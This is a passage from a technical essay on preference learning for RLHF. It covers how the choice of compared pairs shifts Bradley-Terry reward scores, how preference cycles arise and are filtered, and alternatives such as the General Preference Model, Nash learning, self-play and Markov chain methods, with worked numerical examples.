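Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the original model, r is the learned score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy always gives the response with the highest score. The table uses β = 0.1 and an original model that gives A, B and C equally often.

| Comparisons of A with B | A's score | Ranking | Predicted rate of A over B | Policy's most common response |
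|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.79 | A, C, B | 83% | A (over 99%) |
| 100 | 0.42 | A, C, B | 70% | A (98%) |
| 25 | 0 | All equal | 50% | None (33% each) |
| 10 | −0.20 | B, C, A | 40% | B (87%) |
| Almost none | −0.41 | B, C, A | 31% | B (98%) |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row, yet the last ranking reverses the first. When almost nobody compares A with B, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly. B beats C and C beats A, so it scores B above A. The policy trained on these scores nearly always produces B, even though raters would choose A over B nine times out of ten.

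The policy trained on equal numbers is better but not clearly right. It nearly always gives A, and raters prefer C to A 60% of the time. (A mixture of the three can avoid losing to any single response on average, but no ranking by score leads to that mixture.)

The reversal happens when there are fewer than 25 comparisons of A with B for every 100 of each other pair, so that they make up less than one ninth of the data. An engineer could easily cross that threshold without noticing. For instance, if A comes from a new model and B from an old one, and raters mostly compare each with a segment from the model in between, they will rarely see A and B together.

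*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives an even simpler case, rock, paper, scissors. If rock against scissors is the most common pairing and the other two are equally common, a Bradley-Terry model ranks rock first. Sampling all pairings equally avoids this arbitrary ranking but doesn't make the model correct. According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), a complete and balanced design only makes the fitted scores easier to interpret.

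### One label per pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well if Borda count can miss the majority's favourite. They answer that data sets usually contain one label per pair, so every observed win rate is either 0% or 100%.

The following results assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Different people may label different pairs, and the labels may form cycles. If one response wins all its comparisons, the reward model ranks it first. If the labels fit a complete ranking, the model recovers that ranking.

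Both results follow from the condition on wins. Every response takes part in the same number of comparisons, so any response that wins all of its comparisons has the most wins. With three responses, the win totals are 2, 1 and 0 if the labels fit a ranking, and 1 each if they form a cycle, which makes all the scores equal.

When a response wins every comparison, raising its score always lowers the loss, so no finite score is best. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, study when best scores exist, which depends on the pattern of comparisons and on how lopsided the preferences are. A small penalty on large scores solves the problem, and Siththaranjan and colleagues use one that preserves the ranking by wins. Labels that form a cycle need no penalty, so they can be easier to fit than perfectly consistent labels.

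The more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns the winner in the labels, which may not be the winner among all raters. If we separately draw one rater at random for each pair of X, Y and Z, the majority's favourite, X, wins both of its comparisons in only 36% of such data sets (0.6 × 0.6), as often as Y does (0.4 × 0.9). Z wins both in 4%, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%.

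A large reward model also learns from many similar prompts. If X, Y and Z stand for styles of answer that recur across thousands of prompts, the single labels add up to win rates of 60% and 90% for the styles. A model that recognises the styles fits those rates, so Borda count applies again. The theorem therefore has little relevance to useful reward models, because they have to generalise.

Xiao and colleagues point out that their favourable result arises because developers save money by having one person label each pair, and that it could disappear if they paid several. They therefore suggest replacing the answers on each pair with the majority verdict. The reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is called the Copeland rule. X comes first under this rule, with two majority wins to Y's one.

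In the cycle of A, B and C, each response has one majority win, so the Copeland rule gives them equal scores. These scores no longer depend on how often raters compared A with B, provided they did so often enough to establish a majority. But the rule treats the 90% preference for A over B like the two 60% preferences, so it discards the strength of the clearest preference in the data.

### The closest fit to preferences that no score can match

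Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the same compromise in terms of probabilities, without assuming that hidden scores exist. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears. This divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and is zero only if they are identical. With unlimited data, fitting therefore finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, but which model is closest depends on which pairs the engineers chose.

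If some Bradley-Terry model matches the preferences exactly, the weights don't matter, because that model has zero divergence on every pair. Pukdee and colleagues show that such a model exists if the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent given the prompt. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones.

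Suppose a good response generator produces A 60% of the time and B 30%, while a bad one produces each 20% of the time. If engineers always label the good generator's response as chosen, A's score is log 3 and B's is log 1.5, so the model predicts that A beats B 67% of the time. This matches the data, where A is chosen over B in 12% of all comparisons (0.6 × 0.2) and B over A in 6% (0.3 × 0.2), so A wins 67% of the comparisons between the two.

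Independence fails if engineers create a chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two then share most of their text. The Bradley-Terry formula may therefore not fit, but this is not certain, because data without independence can still produce preferences that match the formula exactly.

Pukdee and colleagues tested what happens when the formula is wrong. They altered artificial preferences so that no scores could match them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, about as much as with unaltered preferences. But the predicted probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the formula was right, because more data cannot remove the error that even the best-fitting scores leave.

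In their theory, two things help when data is limited. The first is a large gap between the scores, because a small error is then less likely to reverse the order. The second is high connectivity. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons determine the score differences that matter when the model is used. In the simplest case, it depends on the network formed by linking every pair that raters have compared, and it is low when a few rare comparisons join two large groups.

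High connectivity does not prevent the reversal in the example. Removing the comparisons of A with B halves the connectivity of the triangle, but the three responses are still linked through C. The error bound for that case assumes that a true set of scores exists. It describes how quickly the model's scores approach the true ones, but does not show that a different choice of comparisons would have led to different scores.

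Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them on one of the four, UltraFeedback. Accuracy was lowest, at 74%, for a set with low connectivity to the test questions, and highest, at 82%, for UltraFeedback itself. SHP reached 78%, with smaller score gaps than the two safety-focused sets but higher connectivity. Four data sets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of other differences between the sets. The test labels came from another reward model, which scores responses one at a time, so they cannot contain a cycle. The experiment is therefore evidence that coverage matters, but it doesn't show that real preferences fit the formula.

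### Models whose responses share features

A neural network converts each response into a list of features and calculates the score from those, so two responses with the same features must have the same score. Because the scores cannot be chosen independently, the Borda result no longer has to hold. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward restricted to a weighted sum of features cannot implement Borda count in general.

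*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how the choice of features affects the reward learned from inconsistent comparisons. It assumes that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own scores, and that engineers fit a single reward to the pooled answers. The loss above the lowest achievable level is then exactly the sum of an embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as identical, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score can match.

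Suppose a model's features don't distinguish A from C. A and C beat B 65% of the time on average, so the model ranks them equally, above B. Treating them as the same removes the cycle, so the agreement cost is zero, but the embedding loss is 0.106 per comparison. A model that distinguishes all three has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.095. If the features instead fail to distinguish A from B, C beats them half the time on average, and all three scores are equal. The choice of features can therefore change the ranking even if the preferences and the sampling stay the same.

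Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost from the cycle sum, which is the total of the log-odds around three responses:

$$C=\log\frac{p(A,B)}{p(B,A)}+\log\frac{p(B,C)}{p(C,B)}+\log\frac{p(C,A)}{p(A,C)}$$

The Bradley-Terry formula requires the cycle sum C to be zero, but here it is 2.20 + 0.41 + 0.41, or about 3.0. The lower bound grows with the square of C, but it is loose. In this example it is roughly a sixth of the actual value.

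They conclude that richer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, so an intermediate number of features may be best. In their experiments with artificial data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number.

The split is useful, but a rising agreement cost alone is not a reason to give a reward model coarser features. A model with finer features can always copy a coarser model by ignoring the extra distinctions, so its best total loss is never higher, given unlimited data, perfect fitting and no limits on the scores. In the example, distinguishing A from C reduces the total from 0.106 to 0.095 even though the agreement cost rises. If the total rises with more features, the cause must be something other than the features, such as imperfect fitting or a restriction on the scores. Dong and colleagues' lower bound does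 restrict how confident the reward's predictions can be.

They also warn about repeated training, where the policy produces the responses that raters compare next. Suppose A, B and C start equally common, and after each round each response's frequency is multiplied by e to the power of its score. In the first round, A's score is 0.42 higher than C's. B then becomes rarer, so A gains less from beating it, and its lead over C falls to 0.10 in the second round. In the third, C leads A by 0.16. The scores change because the policy produces a different mix of responses to compare, even though the raters' preferences stay the same. Dong and colleagues prove that this process can settle only when the reward is the same for every response the policy still produces. Fitting the reward model does not guarantee that cycles become rarer during training.

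### Whether the problem is large enough to matter

The case for ignoring cycles is that nobody has shown they are common in human comparisons of clips or responses. Even gambles designed to produce cycles often don't, and majority preferences in large populations form cycles only when people disagree in particular ways. If strong stochastic transitivity holds, a response that beats another also does at least as well as it against any third response. If all pairs are sampled equally, the winner's average win rate cannot be lower, so Borda count agrees with the majority preferences.

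Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if hidden context affects every response like independent noise with the same distribution, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks responses by their average value to raters. That assumption fits a careless rater better than a population divided over values.

But the choice of which pairs to compare can change the fitted scores even when the preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier example, replies A and B differ only by a spelling mistake in B. Suppose raters pick A over B 95% of the time, B over a third reply, C, 50% of the time, and A over C 52% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, A's fitted score is 1.36 above B's, and C's is 0.64 above B's even though raters choose evenly between B and C. If nobody compares A with B directly, A's lead over B shrinks to 0.08. The strength of the training signal against spelling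 mistakes therefore depends on how many pairs that differ only in spelling the engineers include.

Even the shrinkage from order effects, which affects large differences less in proportion than small ones, can reverse two close responses if raters compared one of them with a distant response directly and the other only through intermediate steps. (For robot clips, the learned numbers may also be advantages rather than rewards, which is a separate source of error.)

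Many projects also sample pairs unequally by design. Choosing questions on which reward models disagree favours close pairs, and the responses available for comparison change as the policy changes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average benefit to users from the best possible policy with the benefit from the policy that training produces. When users differ and training penalises departures from the original model, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with how decisively users choose, or have no limit, depending on how engineers sample the pairs. These worst cases don't show how large the loss is in an ordinary data set.

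On balance, sampling deserves more attention than cycles do. Cycles may well be rare, but the Bradley-Terry formula can fail without them, and any such failure makes the scores depend on which comparisons people are asked to make. No one has measured how large this effect is for real reward models.

Engineers could measure it by refitting the model with less weight on some kinds of pairs, such as edited responses or pairs from the same policy. If the formula holds, the scores should change only by random error. In the main example, reducing the weight on comparisons of A with B to a quarter would erase A's lead. With 100 answers to each pair, engineers could also calculate the cycle sum directly. Its standard error would be about 0.44, so a value of 3.0 would be easy to distinguish from zero.

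Neither check works for a pair that nobody compared. The model still predicts that raters will choose A over B 31% of the time, even if the data contain no direct comparison of the two to test that prediction.

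## Removing cycles from the data, or using objectives that allow them

Engineers who find a cycle in their comparisons can treat it as an error and remove comparisons until the rest fit a ranking, or they can keep it and train the policy on an objective that needs no ranking. The two filtering methods described here come from work on AI judges, which can easily compare every pair in a large set, so their results may not apply to human judges.

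### How to find and break a cycle

The comparisons form a graph in which each response is a point and each comparison is an arrow from the winner to the loser. Two responses belong to the same strongly connected component if the arrows lead from one to the other and back. An algorithm that Robert Tarjan published in 1972 finds all of these components quickly. If the comparisons fit a ranking, every response is in a component of its own.

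Suppose four responses fit the ranking A, B, C, D, except that D beats A. The preferences then form a cycle from A through B, C and D back to A, so all four responses are in one group. Removing D over A, one of the six comparisons, would restore the ranking.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes more comparisons than is necessary to break the cycles. It ranks the responses within each group by their number of wins, treating equal numbers as ties, and keeps only the original judgements that agree with this ranking. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Deleting D over A would be enough to remove the cycles. But A and B tie with two wins each, and C and D tie with one each, so the filter also deletes A over B and C over D. In a cycle of three, each response has one win, so the filter deletes all three comparisons.

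*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Topological Consensus Rewards, a method that runs during policy training and tries to remove as few comparisons as possible. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and an AI judge compares every pair. A program then builds a ranking, putting any unbeaten response at the front and any response without a win at the back. If there are neither, it puts the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses next. Finally, it removes every comparison that contradicts the ranking, and each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

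In the example, A and B have the same surplus. If the program puts A first, it removes only D over A, and the rewards are 2, 1, −1 and −2. If it puts B first, it removes two comparisons. Ties like this matter most in a cycle of three, where all three responses have the same surplus, so the tie-breaking rule determines which comparison the program deletes and which response it rewards most. In the previous section's main example, raters pick A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%. If the program works with these majority verdicts, it might delete the one for A over B, because it ignores the size of a majority.

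### What filtering achieved with AI judges

Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Max, a language model from Alibaba, to compare 14 other models' answers to the open-ended questions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. They trained two versions of a much smaller model to imitate its judgements, one on all the data and one on the roughly 80% that the filter kept, and tested both on answers from seven further models. On average, 64.3% of answers belonged to a group with inconsistent preferences when the version trained on all the data judged them, compared with 50.5% for the version trained on the filtered data. Deleting a random 20% of the data made little difference, so the improvement came from which data the filter removed.

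These percentages make the preferences look more cyclic than they are. If seven answers fit a ranking except that the last beats the first, all seven count as inconsistent, although only 5 of the 35 triples contain a cycle. Yu and colleagues also record a tie, with arrows in both directions, whenever swapping the order of two answers changes the judge's verdict. A judge who prefers A to C but ties B with both therefore also counts as inconsistent, even though this pattern, which Luce's coffee drinkers also produce, contains no cycle of strict preferences.

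Filtering raised the judge's agreement with human annotators only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%. A judge can become more coherent without becoming more accurate. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer, even when it was worse, would never produce a cycle.

Liu and colleagues measured the share of prompts on which a judge's verdicts on four responses contain a cycle. It ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Random verdicts without ties would give 62.5%. They then trained language models on 1,000 prompts, using an AI judge to supply the rewards, and ran each experiment five times. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts scored by another AI judge, the larger model reached 52.9 with filtering and 51.6 with the plain win rate as its reward. Both results varied by about one point between runs, so the gain could be chance. The smaller model scored 52.5 and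 51.9. The gain was clearer on the opening questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of ten, where the larger model scored 8.06 with filtering and 7.58 without.

Liu and colleagues also tried reversing the comparisons that caused cycles instead of removing them. This scored 51.0 on Arena-Hard, slightly below no filtering. They conclude that cycles come from uncertainty rather than from firm but mistaken beliefs, but a difference of 0.6 points is too small to support that.

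### Whether the deleted comparisons are errors

The argument for deleting comparisons to remove cycles is that wrong comparisons tend to be in more cycles than correct ones. Suppose ten responses have a true ranking and a judge gets each comparison wrong 20% of the time, independently. If the judge wrongly puts the last response above the first, that error forms a cycle with any response in between that the judge compares correctly with both, which happens 64% of the time. With eight responses in between, the error is in about five cycles on average. If the judge instead ranks the first and last responses correctly, a response in between forms a cycle with them only when both of its comparisons are wrong, which happens 4% of the time, for an average of 0.3 cycles.

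The argument is much weaker for responses of similar quality. When two responses are adjacent in the ranking, a correct comparison and a wrong one each appear in about 1.3 cycles on average, so counting cycles cannot distinguish them. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the comparisons that the program removed were errors, compared with 20% of all comparisons. But the simulations assume that a true ranking exists and that errors are independent, which are the assumptions in question.

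Both groups of researchers acknowledge that cycles can have other causes. Yu and colleagues describe three answers, which we can call A, B and C. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C for rigour; B, C, A for richness; and C, A, B for vividness. A judge who prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The filter would delete all three verdicts even though the judge made no mistake.

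When the data pools several raters' preferences, deleting a comparison to break a cycle can favor one group of raters over the others. In the earlier example, 45% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, A, B. The majorities are 65% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 55% for C over A. Deleting the smallest majority leaves the first group's ranking, A, B, C, and discards the preference of the 55% who prefer C to A. Deleting either of the other comparisons would leave the ranking of one of the other groups. Deleting all three avoids this choice, but then the reward model scores these responses based on what it has learned from other prompts.

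The published version of *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a check with human annotators, who agreed with each other on 34.4% of the discarded data and 52.6% of the retained data. The researchers take this to confirm that the discarded comparisons were of low quality. But people also agree less when they want different things, so the check cannot separate careless judging from real disagreement. Asking the same people twice, as in Birnbaum's design, would help distinguish the two. Until someone does this, deleting cycles risks the same mistake as dropping raters who seem inconsistent.

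### Models that judge two responses together

The other approach begins by replacing the reward model with a model that can represent cycles. The simplest way is to give a language model the prompt and both responses and train it to predict which response people prefer. Because the model doesn't score each response separately, it can predict A over B, B over C and C over A.

This loses complementarity along with transitivity. A language model reads the two responses in order, so its prediction can change when they swap places. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that shuffling the order in the training data reduces the problem but leaves the predictions very uneven. Engineers can restore complementarity by running the model in both orders and averaging, which doubles the number of predictions. Comparing every pair among 16 responses then takes 240 predictions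 instead of 120, while a reward model needs only 16 scores.

Zhang and colleagues designed their General Preference Model to avoid both problems. It gives each response a short list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest case there are two, x and y, and the log-odds that a rater picks A over B are

$$s(A,B)=x_A\,y_B-x_B\,y_A,\qquad P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(s(A,B)\big)$$

The formula for s is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping A and B changes its sign but not its size, so the two probabilities add up to one. If y is 1 for every response, s is x<sub>A</sub> − x<sub>B</sub> and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Letting y vary removes the guarantee of transitivity. For example, giving A the numbers (1, 0), B (0, 2.20) and C (−0.18, −0.41) reproduces all three win rates in the main example. Longer lists add one such term for each pair of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues prove that long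 enough lists can match any win rates that satisfy complementarity. The model then has no misfit to spread between pairs of responses, so with plenty of data it no longer matters how often engineers asked about each pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four small data sets full of cycles. It predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50% and 63%. A single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the best possible. But the researchers had built the cycles themselves from existing ratings of responses for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities, by changing the quality from one pair to the next. They might judge A against B on honesty, for example, and B against C on helpfulness. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but it doesn't show that people's preferences contain them.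 Engineers who knew which quality each comparison concerned could have fitted an ordinary score for each quality.

The model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, scoring 91.9% against 90.6% in the larger of two versions. Its ability to represent cycles cannot explain this, because each question has one better and one worse response, and a model that gives each response a single score could get them all right. When Zhang and colleagues used the model to train a chatbot, the chatbot won more often on AlpacaEval than one trained with Bradley-Terry, but its answers were longer. In one typical comparison, it won 48% of the time against 44%, but after a correction for length it won 38% against 42%.

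### Choosing a policy by playing a game

A model that compares pairs of responses does not assign each response a reward, so the policy needs a different objective. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed one called Nash learning from human feedback. They treat training as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and a rater picks the better answer. They look for a policy that does as well as possible against the policy that beats it most often.

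Complementarity makes the game fair. If one policy wins 60% of the time, the other wins 40%, so whatever one gains above 50% the other loses. Both can also choose from the same responses, so game theorists call this a symmetric zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in a finite zero-sum game has a mixture of options with the best possible guarantee, and that the two players' guarantees add up to the total payoff, which here is 100%. In a symmetric game the guarantees must be equal, so each is 50%. Some mixture of responses therefore wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. If both players use it, neither can gain by changing, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

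In the main example, let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C in this mixture. If a rival always gives A, its chance of winning is 40 percentage points above even against B and 10 points below even against C, so it breaks even against the mixture if 0.4b = 0.1c. A rival that always gives B breaks even if 0.4a = 0.1c, and one that always gives C breaks even if a = b. Since the shares add up to one, the mixture is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C.

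C has the largest share, although A has the highest average win rate, because a policy relying on A would lose to C, and one relying on B would lose badly to A. Any policy that always gives the same response loses to some rival at least 60% of the time, while the mixture wins at least half the time against any rival.

Munos and colleagues also penalise both players for moving away from the original model, as is common when training on a reward. The solution follows the same formula as before, with each response's win rate against the policy replacing its learned score. If the original model gives the three responses equally often and the penalty strength β is again 0.1, the solution is 39% A, 13% B and 48% C.

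In 2024, Gokul Swamy and colleagues applied the same idea to trajectories in a method called self-play preference optimisation. Because the game is symmetric, one policy can play both sides. The policy produces several trajectories, a rater or a preference model compares them with each other, and each trajectory's reward is the share of the others that it beats. This reward doesn't have to be divided between steps in advance, so the method can handle the rater who wants both rooms cleaned, even though no fixed reward for each room can express that rater's preferences.

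The reward changes as the policy does. As in the earlier example of repeated training, A does best at first, but C overtakes it as A becomes more common. The policy can circle the equilibrium for a long time, so Zhang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from every round of their self-play method converges. To use that average, engineers would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each answer. The published tests instead score the version from a single round.

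### Two proposals from 2026

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the General Preference Model, with two numbers per response, cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. The numbers give each response a direction on a plane, and A beats B if B's direction lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's. The directions of a cycle's members must spread all the way round, so they cannot all lie within the half-turn that one response beats. Using more numbers per response helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number, there is some cycle for which no response can beat every member.

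Their hybrid reward-cyclic model adds an ordinary score to the antisymmetric term:

$$s(A,B)=\big[r(A)-r(B)\big]+c(A,B)$$

Here c is the General Preference Model's formula. The idea comes from a theorem in game theory that any antisymmetric set of log-odds is the sum of a ranking part and a purely cyclic part. In the main example, each response's ranking score is its average log-odds against all three responses, including zero against itself. The scores are 0.60 for A, −0.60 for B and 0 for C. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves an advantage of 1.0 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, each one third of the cycle sum.

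On RewardBench 2, a harder test of reward models, the hybrid averaged 57.6% with a small language model, against 55.9% for Bradley-Terry and 56.4% for the better version of the General Preference Model. With a larger language model, it averaged 71.0%, against 70.1% for each of the others. In theory, the hybrid's cyclic part should average to zero, but Huang and colleagues found that it did not, and they acknowledge that it may contain some of the ranking.

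The gains were larger when the model was used to train a chatbot. With the smaller preference model, the chatbot scored 46.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 42.1% for the General Preference Model and 40.9% for Bradley-Terry. This is weak evidence that keeping cycles helps, because the training schedule reduces their weight. In round t, it multiplies the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round and 42% of its full weight in the third and last round.

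*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) uses a Markov chain instead of a game. The chain starts with a response from the original model and repeatedly replaces it, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one. The probability of moving from x to y is proportional to the original model's probability of producing y times e<sup>U(x,y)</sup>, where U is larger the more people prefer y to x. After enough steps, the probability of each response converges.

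If U is the log-odds in the main example, then from A the procedure moves to C 57% of the time, stays at A 38% and moves to B 4%. It settles at 42% A, 21% B and 37% C. Koriyama and Liang prove that the procedure converges quickly, and faster the closer U is to a difference between scores. If U is exactly a difference between scores, the procedure and the penalised game both give the same policy as ordinary training on a reward. If U is only slightly cyclic, their policies stay close to each other, and most of the correction for cycles happens by the second step. These results are mathematical and do not show that people would like the resulting answers better.

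The table compares the policies for the main example, again with an original model that gives A, B and C equally often. The third row uses log-odds instead of win rates, as Zhang and colleagues do when they train a policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Strongest rival's win rate | Policy's win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Equilibrium, win rates | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
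| Equilibrium, log-odds | 13% | 13% | 73% | 52% | 50% |
| Equilibrium with penalty | 39% | 13% | 48% | 53% | 53% |
| Markov chain | 42% | 21% | 37% | 55% | 52% |

### Objections to keeping the cycles

Koriyama and Liang consider the game too pessimistic, because it prepares the policy for an opponent chosen to exploit its weaknesses. In the last column, for example, the unpenalised equilibrium does no better than the original model, while a policy that always gives A beats that model 60% of the time. Protection against the strongest rival is more useful when engineers do not know what their policy will compete with. If they mainly want to improve on the model they have, the penalised version is a reasonable compromise.

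Randomness is another drawback. The equilibrium gives B to one user in six, although nine raters in ten prefer A to B. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, which already varies its answers. Where raters disagree, a mixture also gives each group its favourite some of the time, and Koriyama and Liang note that Munos and colleagues count this diversity as an advantage. Randomness is harder to justify if the cycle comes from noise, or if the policy controls a robot whose movements people need to predict. Engineers also lose the guarantee if they remove the randomness afterwards. For example, a chatbot that gives only its most likely response would always give C, but raters prefer B to C 60% of the time.

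Comparing pairs of responses need not take much computation. The General Preference Model processes each response once, as a reward model does, then compares responses with simple arithmetic. Engineers can also estimate a response's win rate from a few opponents instead of all of them. But if human raters replaced the model, every round of self-play would need new judgements.

The solution also depends on which responses are available. If the policy can give only A or B, the equilibrium is always A. Adding C makes A and B equally likely, even though raters' preferences between those two haven't changed. This is a drawback, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to a cycle is no more stable. Suppose the policy can produce five nearly identical versions of C, and raters compare every pair equally often. A Bradley-Terry model then ranks B first instead of A, while the equilibrium still gives A and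 B one sixth each and divides the remaining two thirds among the versions of C. But if one response beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium gives only that response, however many losing alternatives engineers add. In the earlier example of five people choosing a colour, it picks blue whether or not green is an option.
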